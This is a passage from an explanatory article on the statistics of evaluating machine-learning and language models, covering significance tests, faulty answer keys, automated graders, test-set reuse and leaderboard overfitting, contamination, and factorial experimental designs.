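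*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether optimizing a language model has damaged it, compares this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing their results by question helps whenever the same questions tend to be hard for both. Wang measured this effect on many pairs of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach conventional significance without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because mostly the same questions are hard for similar models, so most of the noise left in the difference comes from variation between runs on the same question.

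Planning a comparison includes working out how large a difference the test could detect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points with one run per question, or about 7.5 points with ten. Differences at the top of leaderboards can be far smaller. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the three leading models in September 2026 scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place were about one and a half questions apart. Many researchers don't check whether such gaps could be due to chance. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

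These intervals rely on the bell-curve shortcut, so they too are unreliable on small tests. Specialist benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. For comparisons, they recommend calculating the probability that one model is better, using a prior that makes every accuracy equally likely for each model. If one model answers 18 of 20 questions correctly and another answers 14, this gives a 93.5% probability that the first has the higher true accuracy. This simple version ignores the pairing, but they also give a paired version that accounts for it and can produce narrower intervals.

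### Wrong answer keys

The scores themselves can also be wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes three common causes: an ambiguous question, a mistaken answer key, and a scoring program that rejects a right answer, such as "$4.00" where it expects "4".

These errors distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 road-sign photographs have wrong labels and the network reads all 100 signs correctly. If the test records 120 failures, 100 of them are false, and the network's real failure rate is about 0.2%, not 1.2%. Wrong labels can also hide real failures. If the training photographs contain the same labelling mistake, the network may learn it, and the test will then count its wrong answers as correct. In either case, a bigger test set narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't correct the error.

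Recent audits have found many more errors than that. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a page about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the four tiers. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays the finding that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. So the faulty answer key distorted the scores much more than the comparison between models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken.

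Audits can disagree about how many of a benchmark's answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found published evidence against 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. An update to that post says that Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

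Checking every question takes a lot of work, so auditors look for suspicious ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An AI system with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of them and upheld 23.8% of the flags. The paper warns that 23.8% is not the benchmarks' error rate, because it checked only questions on which many models disagreed with the key. This kind of audit also tends to raise scores, because it finds questions where models lost a mark to a wrong key but misses those where they matched a wrong key.

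In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use a close relative of the mixed model above to find questions whose answer keys may be wrong. Roughly, a question is suspicious if strong models get it wrong more often than weak ones. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they found that 95% of their 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled. Wang doubts that anyone can reliably single out individual questions when answers vary a lot between runs, but their result shows that it is possible for the worst cases.

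To estimate the overall error rate, auditors need a random sample of questions and a reliable way to judge them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had marked the better of two chatbot replies. An AI arbiter rejected the human label for 31.5% of suspicious pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. But any two of the study's three arbiters agreed on only 60 to 68% of pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of arbiter.

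### Automated graders

Many answers, such as essays or explanations, have no answer key. Testers often have another language model grade them, and its errors bias the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, the grader accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them.

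If the testers know the two rates, they can undo the bias. Let q₁ be the share of right answers the grader accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects, and s the share of all answers it passes. The true accuracy is

(s + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

which gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. To estimate q₁ and q₀, people score a sample of the answers that the grader has also scored.

Uncertainty in these estimates makes the correction imprecise, so Lee and colleagues ask whether the human scores would be more useful on their own. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the human-scored sample, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of other answers. Averaging 200 human scores gives a standard error of 3.5 points. For accuracies near 50%, the correction is more precise than human scoring alone only if the grader is right at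 least 85% of the time on both right and wrong answers. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of replies, met that threshold, but one did on an easier benchmark.

A different correction, from a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, uses the same human scores more efficiently. If people pass 51% of a random subsample and the grader passes 61% of it, the testers subtract 10 points from the grader's overall score. In the example above, the standard error is about 3.1 points, which is smaller than with human scoring alone. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the proportion of right answers in the subsample differs from that in the test. Their own formula corrects for this difference, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same.

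*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that those rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one grader's value was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

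Testers can avoid both problems by drawing a separate random subsample for each model from the answers they want to grade. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. All these corrections treat the human scores as the truth, so where people disagree about what counts as a right answer, testers must first choose a rule for deciding.

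## Using the same test set many times

The range of 1.00% to 1.43% for the road-sign network's failure rate assumes that the engineers stopped changing the network before they saw its score. Suppose they instead use the score to adjust the training, test the new version on the same 10,000 photographs, and repeat this every week for a year. Each version then depends on earlier scores, and so on which photographs happened to be in the test set. This practice, called adaptive reuse, can make the score much too good even if nobody cheats and the photographs stay secret.

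### A thousand models fixed in advance

Testing many models on one test set does little harm if the engineers choose all the models first. With k models, the probability that at least one observed failure rate misses the true one by ε or more is no more than the sum of the k separate probabilities, each of which Hoeffding's inequality limits. This is the union bound:

P(at least one rate misses by ε or more) ≤ 2k e^(−2nε²)

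Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 photographs, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The margin grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm. The range from the tighter KL bound also widens slowly. If the network with 120 failures is one of 1,000 models, the range for its failure rate widens from 0.93–1.52% to 0.77–1.77%.

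The calculation is valid only if none of the models depends on the test photographs. This condition usually fails in machine-learning competitions, which Blum and Hardt (2015) studied in *The Ladder*. Contestants receive the test items without the answers, submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again.

### Scoring 60% by guessing

A contestant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the test has 10,000 photographs, some of which contain a road sign.

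1. The contestant writes 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, but the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
2. The contestant submits all the lists and notes the scores.
3. Wherever a list scored below 50%, the contestant reverses every answer in it, so that 49.4% becomes 50.6%. The lists now score 50.4% on average.
4. For each photograph, the contestant takes a majority vote of the 1,000 lists and submits the result.

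On a typical photograph, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are right. Since 500 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, the final list is right on about 60% of the photographs. On new photographs, the same vote among random guessers would be right half the time.

The error of 10 points is far outside the margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 fixed models because the final list was not one of the 1,000. The contestant built it from their scores. Each score determined whether to reverse a list, so the contestant could have ended up with any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final lists. Applying the union bound to all of them gives a margin of 18.7 points, which covers the error. The union bound must therefore include every model the feedback could have led to, and there can be far more of these than models tested.

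A contestant who discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them gets about 57%. The excess grows roughly as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt give the same √k growth for the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and how precisely it reports scores. It also ranks the final entries on a separate part of the test set, which protects the final ranking but not the public one.

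### Telling developers less

Suppose a colleague keeps the road-sign photographs and tells the engineers only whether each new version beats the best one so far. The first version doesn't depend on the test set. There are two possible second versions, one for each reply, four possible third versions, and so on. Over ten versions, there are 1,023 possible models, and the union bound covers all of them with a margin of 2.3 points. If the engineers instead divided the photographs into ten fresh test sets of 1,000, the margin for ten versions would be 5.5 points.

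Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives slightly more information. It reports a score, rounded to a multiple of a step size η, only when a submission beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Suppose the step is 2 points and the first random list gets a reported score of 50%. The reply then changes only if another random list scores above 52%, which is four standard deviations above its true accuracy. There is about a 97% chance that none of the other 999 lists does, leaving the contestant with nothing from which to build a better vote.

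The proof counts possible histories, as in the example of the ten versions. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so a list of when the improvements occurred and what the new scores were describes the whole history. A larger η shortens this list but makes the reported scores coarser. The best choice of η gives an error that shrinks with the cube root of n and grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

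The Ladder's guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 photographs and 1,000 submissions, the guaranteed margin of error is more than 15 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that reducing this to one point would take a million examples, which it argues would help contestants more as training data. It also points out that a contestant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. But nobody had found an attack that came close to the theoretical limit, so the Ladder may work better than its guarantee. In Blum and Hardt's own simulated attack, its scores were only slightly biased, and on submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle.

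The Ladder tracks only the best score so far. A second defence, the reusable holdout, gives accuracy estimates for any model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a version called Thresholdout. When the engineers ask for a model's accuracy, a program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which the engineers could have worked out themselves. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. Each noisy reply uses up part of a budget B, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

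The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. Together, the two kinds of noise provide differential privacy, which means that replacing any one held-out photograph changes the probability of any set of replies by at most a factor of e^(2B/(σn)), where σ sets the amount of noise. With B = 10, σ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this factor is about 1.22. A model that the engineers choose using such replies can't depend much on any single photograph, so it can't closely fit the chance features of the sample.

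### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Benchmark users have rarely adopted these defences, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions.

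Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come from adaptive reuse or from a distribution shift that made the new images slightly harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing older and newer models. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test sets, because researchers developed them after the most tuning on the old ones, but they lost the least. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early network, fell by 12.5 points, and the best model fell by 10.7. The order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. When Recht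 and colleagues selected only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

They concluded that distribution shift caused most of the drop. Their comparison could miss inflation that raised all the models' scores equally, but ten years of tuning probably wouldn't have helped AlexNet as much as its successors.

### Recipes that fit in 32 tokens

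The random-guessing attack shows that reusing a test set can produce badly misleading scores, so the ImageNet result needs an explanation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that successful methods are short to describe. Researchers may look at thousands of scores, but they often end up with a familiar type of network and a few settings. The number of such combinations is limited, so the union bound over all of them stays small.

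One test of this idea used AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier work. One agent, the explorer, wrote training programs and tried to improve a model's score on a validation set. A second agent read the explorer's records and summarized the method in a prompt of 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data. All three were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. A separate holdout set, hidden from all three, measured real performance.

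The tasks for the eight datasets included predicting income from census records, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generating images, and modelling text. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight. The researchers compressed the explorer's method at each of 41 points where its score had improved. With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it in 38 of the 41 cases. With a blank prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts contained useful information. A text model with about 30 unusual settings could be reproduced from 16 tokens but not from 8.

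The short prompts alone give only a weak guarantee. If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the margin is √(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). For 32 tokens, an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, it is almost 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats all strings of tokens, including nonsense, as equally likely. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

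A second experiment gives a much better guarantee. The explorer learned only whether each model beat its best so far, and still did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The experiment allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in at most C(49, 6), or about 14 million, ways. Once the training data and the random choices are fixed, each of these histories leads to one model. The union bound therefore applies to about 14 million models that don't depend on the validation set. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, and all the margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

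On the five classification datasets, the researchers used the tighter KL bound and got margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the margin in every case. The team has to choose the limits of 50 and seven before seeing the results, or the bound is invalid.

The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score above all else. For several datasets, they also used much smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 points and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short prompt is therefore a good warning sign, at least for crude overfitting.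 These explorers mostly overfitted by training on the validation examples, so the experiment provides less evidence about the subtler problem of gradually adapting to scores.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Textbooks forbid using the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the step size for each parameter update. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke this rule to measure the harm. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, using eight types of network on each benchmark. In each run, they trained 30 models, each with randomly drawn settings. They then compared the test scores of two models, the one that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set.

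Choosing on the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on the smallest language benchmark. For 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning every network on the test set left the ranking unchanged on three benchmarks. On the other two, a single pair of almost equal networks changed places.

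This supports comparing networks tuned in the same way, but it doesn't make the scores themselves right. Mixing the two kinds of tuning is unfair. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival they had not beaten before. They also acknowledge that random search is the mildest form of reuse, because no setting depends on earlier scores. An ordinary union bound therefore covers the 30 models in a run, as it does the 1,000 models fixed in advance.

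Searching for a good prompt for a language model creates a similar bias. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the winning prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the average score over ten such splits was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on all the questions. This isolates the bias better than another of their comparisons, in which the winner scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value on average. That reference gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight, so much of the difference is between the best prompt and a typical one.

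### Reporting scores on several tasks

The reassuring results mostly concern benchmarks that report a single score. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. But language-model benchmarks often report results on five or ten tasks, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder's protection can disappear when several scores are reported.

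Suppose three models have error rates of 10%, 40% and 90% on one task and 90%, 40% and 10% on a second. With equal weights, their averages are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third model doesn't set a record, and that is all its developer learns. But the third model is the best one for a user who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard for users with different priorities has to report this model's result, and each such report reveals something about the test set.

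The number of models that can be clearly best for some choice of weights grows exponentially with the number of tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

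Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks using recorded answers. They made thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. They submitted the resulting combinations and built a final one by majority vote, much like the contestant with the random lists. In one version, the leaderboard reported only new records for the overall score. In the other, it reported a combination's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one.

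On average over the four benchmarks, the final combination came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% with overall scores alone. It never came first on the held-out questions. Even the simpler leaderboard therefore often produced false winners, partly because it reported tiny improvements. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores.

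These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, their result means that the ImageNet replication is weak evidence about benchmarks with many scores, because ImageNet researchers mostly followed a single accuracy figure.

### AI agents that test their own changes

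An agent that rewrites its own prompts or code can test hundreds of changes on the same benchmark and build on each one that seems to help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways such an agent can accept a useless change. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, testing for many rounds creates more opportunities for such lucky scores, and the agent adapts later candidates to earlier results on the same tasks.

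In one experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data, up to eight per round for 200 rounds. The researchers compared several rules for accepting changes and checked each accepted change on 50,000 examples that none of the rules could use. Under the worst rule, with 2,000 evaluation examples, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement.

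The REUSE method shows the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and counts the possible histories. It compares each candidate with the current program using the test that treats disagreements as tosses of a fair coin, but it requires much stronger evidence as the search continues. If the overall error probability is 5%, each candidate in the first round is allowed an error probability of 0.16%. By round 50, after three accepted changes, the allowance is about 10⁻¹⁴, so a candidate needs nearly 50 wins without a loss to pass.

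REUSE accepted no useless changes in 60 runs, and with 2,000 examples it improved accuracy by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the best competing method. It could reveal so little because the agent also had 20,000 development examples for trying out ideas.

The rival method that reached 7.04 points accepted 75 useless changes over its 30 runs, but its evaluation score overstated its total improvement by only 0.43 points. The experiment also does not show that adaptation caused most of the mistakes, because a simpler correction that allows for the number of tests but ignores adaptation also accepted no useless changes. With 2,000 examples, however, this correction was so strict that accuracy improved by only 2.35 points.

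### When test items enter the training data

Contamination means that test items or their answers have entered a model's training data. It can happen before anyone tests the model, so it doesn't require reusing the test set. If the road-sign network had memorized 2,000 of the 10,000 test photographs and misread 2% of new ones, its measured failure rate would be about 1.6%. Language models are especially prone to contamination because developers train them on huge collections of text that may include published benchmarks.

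Contamination and repeated feedback need separate defences. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, but their attack on one fixed set of its questions still produced a false winner in 88% of trials. Limiting feedback doesn't help with items a model has already memorized. Bertran and colleagues' guarantees assume that the agents learn about the validation set only through the replies, but Claude might have seen some of these public datasets in training. They argue that it hadn't, because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They also barred the agents from using pretrained image models on ImageNet. But they accept that datasets collected after Claude's training would settle the question better.

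Another solution is a sequestered test set, which an independent body keeps private and uses to test models that developers submit. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation on this basis. Organizations supply unpublished datasets, and NIST runs the submitted models on them and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. At launch it had three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and users shouldn't expect similar results on new data and tasks.

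Sequestering the test data prevents developers from training on it, but published scores still give them information about it. A developer who repeatedly submits revised models to the same test is like the contestant with the random lists. The host can limit the damage by restricting the number of submissions or by reporting only clear improvements.

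## Designed experiments that vary the test conditions

However well engineers protect their test set, it shows them how often the network fails but not why. A company whose network misreads 1.2% of photographs can't tell from this rate whether to fit a lens washer, buy a better camera or collect more training photographs at dusk. Sorting the failures by condition may not identify the cause, because conditions in ordinary recordings tend to occur together. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an extreme example from chemistry. In four runs of a process, both runs at 250 degrees use 1.0% catalyst and both at 200 degrees use 1.5%. If the yields differ, either the temperature or the catalyst may be responsible, and more runs on the same pattern won't show which. Statisticians call such effects confounded.

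A designed experiment separates the effects by including combinations that ordinary recordings rarely contain, such as a dirty lens on a bright day.

### Planning the experiment

NIST's *What are the steps of DOE?* (the initials stand for "design of experiments") lists seven steps, from setting objectives to using the results. For the road-sign network, the procedure might look like this:

1. State the question. The engineers want to know how much dusk and a dirty lens each lower accuracy, and whether the two together do more damage than their separate effects suggest.
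2. Choose factors and levels. Lighting has the levels day and dusk. The lens is either clean or sprayed with a measured amount of mud.
3. Assign the runs. Two factors with two levels each give four combinations, called cells. The engineers photograph 1,000 signs in all four.
4. Randomise what they can. At each visit to a sign, a coin toss decides which lens comes first. Otherwise the dirty lens might always get the later and darker photograph.
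5. Block. Each sign forms a block, a group of runs that share a nuisance condition. A faded sign is faded in all four cells, so it affects them all and largely drops out of the comparison.
6. Replicate. The engineers spread the work over 20 days. A thousand photographs from one evening would mostly show how the network copes with that evening. Running the network twice on the same photograph doesn't count as replication.
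7. Fit a model, meaning an equation that gives the accuracy for each combination of levels.
8. Check the equation's predictions on fresh photographs.

NIST also advises experimenters to check their measuring devices first (for a network, these include the answer key and any automated grader), make sure that every planned run is feasible, avoid unplanned changes halfway through, and keep the raw data as well as the averages. It recommends several small experiments over one big one, because experimenters can use the results of each to design the next. If the engineers change the network between experiments, they need new photographs for the final experiment, for the reasons that apply to any reused test set.

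### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the network reads these shares of the signs correctly:

| | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 98% | 95% |
| Dirty lens | 96% | 80% |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the result when the factor changes from one level to the other. Accuracy averages 97% by day and 87.5% at dusk, so the main effect of dusk is −9.5 points. Accuracy averages 96.5% with a clean lens and 88% with a dirty one, so the main effect of dirt is −8.5 points.

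These averages don't show how much the effect of dusk depends on the lens. Dusk lowers the score by 3 points when the lens is clean and by 16 when it is dirty. The interaction is half the difference between these two effects, (−16 − (−3))/2 = −6.5 points.

An engineer who varied one factor at a time would miss the interaction between dusk and dirt. Starting from a 98% success rate with a clean lens by day, the engineer would find that dusk lowers the rate by 3 points and dirt lowers it by 2, and would predict 98 − 3 − 2 = 93% for a dirty lens at dusk. The actual rate is 80%, so the network fails almost three times as often as predicted.

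To write the results as an equation, let L be −1 by day and +1 at dusk, and let D be −1 for a clean lens and +1 for a dirty one:

accuracy = 92.25 − 4.75L − 4.25D − 3.25LD

The first number is the average of the four cells. The others are half the effects, because the two levels of each factor are two units apart. If the 4,000 photographs were independent, each effect would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 95% interval for the interaction would run from −8.1 to −4.9. Each of the three estimates uses all 4,000 photographs, so a factorial design needs fewer photographs than a separate experiment for each factor. Blocking by sign usually narrows the intervals, and differences between days widen them.

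This equation has four coefficients, so its exact fit to the four cells is no evidence that it is right. The engineers can test it with new runs at an intermediate setting, such as a half-dirty lens at dusk (L = 1, D = 0), where it predicts 87.5% accuracy. If the network reads 94% of the new photographs correctly, a little mud is nearly harmless, and the engineers need to add a third level of lens dirt to the experiment.

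Researchers define interactions in different ways. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which describes an experiment with three levels each of output format, persona and urgency, subtracts the one-at-a-time prediction from the actual result. In the road-sign example this gives 80 − 93 = −13 points, twice the figure above. The effects in that prediction must be measured from the baseline cell. With two factors, using the averaged main effects instead gives a prediction of 98 − 9.5 − 8.5 = 80%, which always matches the actual result, so every interaction seems to vanish. With three factors, the remainder also includes any interaction between just two of them, so a large value doesn't show that all three conditions are needed to cause the damage.

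Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Dusk multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 and dirt doubles it, which would give 10% for both together if there were no interaction in ratios. The observed rate is 20%, so there is an interaction on this scale as well. If it had been 10%, there would have been an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios.

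Interactions in real networks can be large, and can make the combined effect of two changes smaller or larger than their separate effects suggest. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks that steer a simulated car while varying the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. One network, trained only on rural summer days in dry weather, scored 100% for successful driving in those conditions, 92.1% on rural roads at night and 60.6% in towns by day. Adding the two drops together predicts a score of 52.7% in towns at night, but the network scored 84.8%. Averaged over their networks, moving to town and changing from day to night each lowered the score by 31%, but both together lowered it by only 29%. They suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see. By contrast, changing from spring to summer and from day to night together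 lowered scores by 81%.

### From cell results to accuracy in use

The network's average accuracy over the road-sign design is 92.25%, but this is not its accuracy in use, because the average gives each cell a weight of 25% and cars seldom drive with a dirty lens at dusk. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) similarly cautions that the results of its factorial experiment describe the designed combinations, not a natural sample of user requests.

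To estimate accuracy in use, the engineers weight each cell by how often it occurs. Suppose 80% of photographs in use come from a clean lens by day, 10% from a clean lens at dusk, 8% from a dirty lens by day and 2% from a dirty lens at dusk. Accuracy in use is then

0.80 × 98 + 0.10 × 95 + 0.08 × 96 + 0.02 × 80 = 97.2%

The weights also help with the decision about the lens washer. If a washer kept every lens clean, accuracy in use would rise only from 97.2% to 97.6%, even though the main effect of dirt is −8.5 points, because more than half of all failures happen in the easiest conditions, by day with a clean lens. The washer would help more in winter, and the engineers can calculate by how much from the same cell results, without taking more photographs. With winter frequencies of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%, accuracy would be 93.6%, and the washer would raise it to 96.8%.

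They do need to know how often the conditions occur together. In the year-round figures, 12% of photographs are taken at dusk and 10% with a dirty lens. Multiplying these gives 1.2% for photographs taken at dusk with a dirty lens, but the actual figure is 2%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes similar dependencies in the weather. Snow falls mainly in winter, when the sun is lower, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. The paper therefore proposes including common causes such as season, time of day and temperature, and linking them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each condition depends on the conditions that influence it.

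A designed experiment is less efficient than a random sample for estimating accuracy in use. With 4,000 independent photographs, the experiment's weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points even if the weights are exactly right, compared with 0.26 for a random sample of the same size. But the random sample would contain only about 80 photographs taken with a dirty lens at dusk, so its estimate for those conditions would have a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the designed experiment.

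Carmakers combine the two sources of information. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety case for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They use designed experiments, field data and expert judgement to estimate how parts of the system perform and what situations arise. They then simulate randomly drawn situations to estimate the overall risk. This resembles the weighting above but accounts for the severity of each collision as well as its probability.

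### Testing only half the combinations

The number of cells multiplies with every factor. If the engineers add rain and speed to lighting and dirt, with two levels each, they have 16 cells, and each may take several days of driving. A fractional factorial design tests only some of them. A half-fraction of four factors uses these eight runs, where + stands for dusk, a dirty lens, rain and high speed:

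| Run | Lighting | Lens | Rain | Speed | Lighting × lens | Rain × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The first three columns contain every combination of lighting, lens and rain. The engineers find the sign for speed in each run by multiplying the signs of the other three factors. Each factor is at each level in four runs, so they can still estimate all four main effects.

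An interaction between two factors is the average result where the product of their signs is + minus the average where it is −. The last two columns are identical, so the estimates for lighting with lens and for rain with speed are the same number, the sum of the two interactions. An estimate of −6.5 could come entirely from dirt at dusk or entirely from speed in the rain. Interactions of +4 and −4 would cancel, giving an estimate of zero. Lighting with rain is likewise indistinguishable from lens with speed, and lighting with speed from lens with rain, following the general pattern NIST gives. The estimate of each main effect also includes the interaction of the other three factors. Experimenters usually assume that three-factor interactions are small, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

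The engineers can resolve the doubt without running the other eight cells. NIST's method is to take the four runs at one level of a factor and repeat them at the other level, so here the engineers would repeat the four day runs at dusk. The resulting 12 runs let them separate all six two-factor interactions, if they ignore interactions among three or more factors. The estimates are correlated, so they are no more precise than eight runs would give in an ideal design. The engineers must also estimate 12 quantities from the 12 runs, including any difference between the two batches, which leaves no runs to measure the noise. They can partly make up for this by using the variation between photographs within each run.

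The more factors there are, the more runs a fractional design avoids. Eight factors have 256 combinations, but NIST gives a 48-run design that can estimate all eight main effects and all 28 two-factor interactions. Fractional designs are most useful when runs are expensive, as with test drives. When a computer can alter stored photographs and the network can read thousands of them a minute, engineers can simply run every combination of four factors. For dozens of factors, testers use covering arrays and space-filling designs, which spread the tests over the conditions without trying to separate every effect.

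### A planted effect and a switch that does nothing

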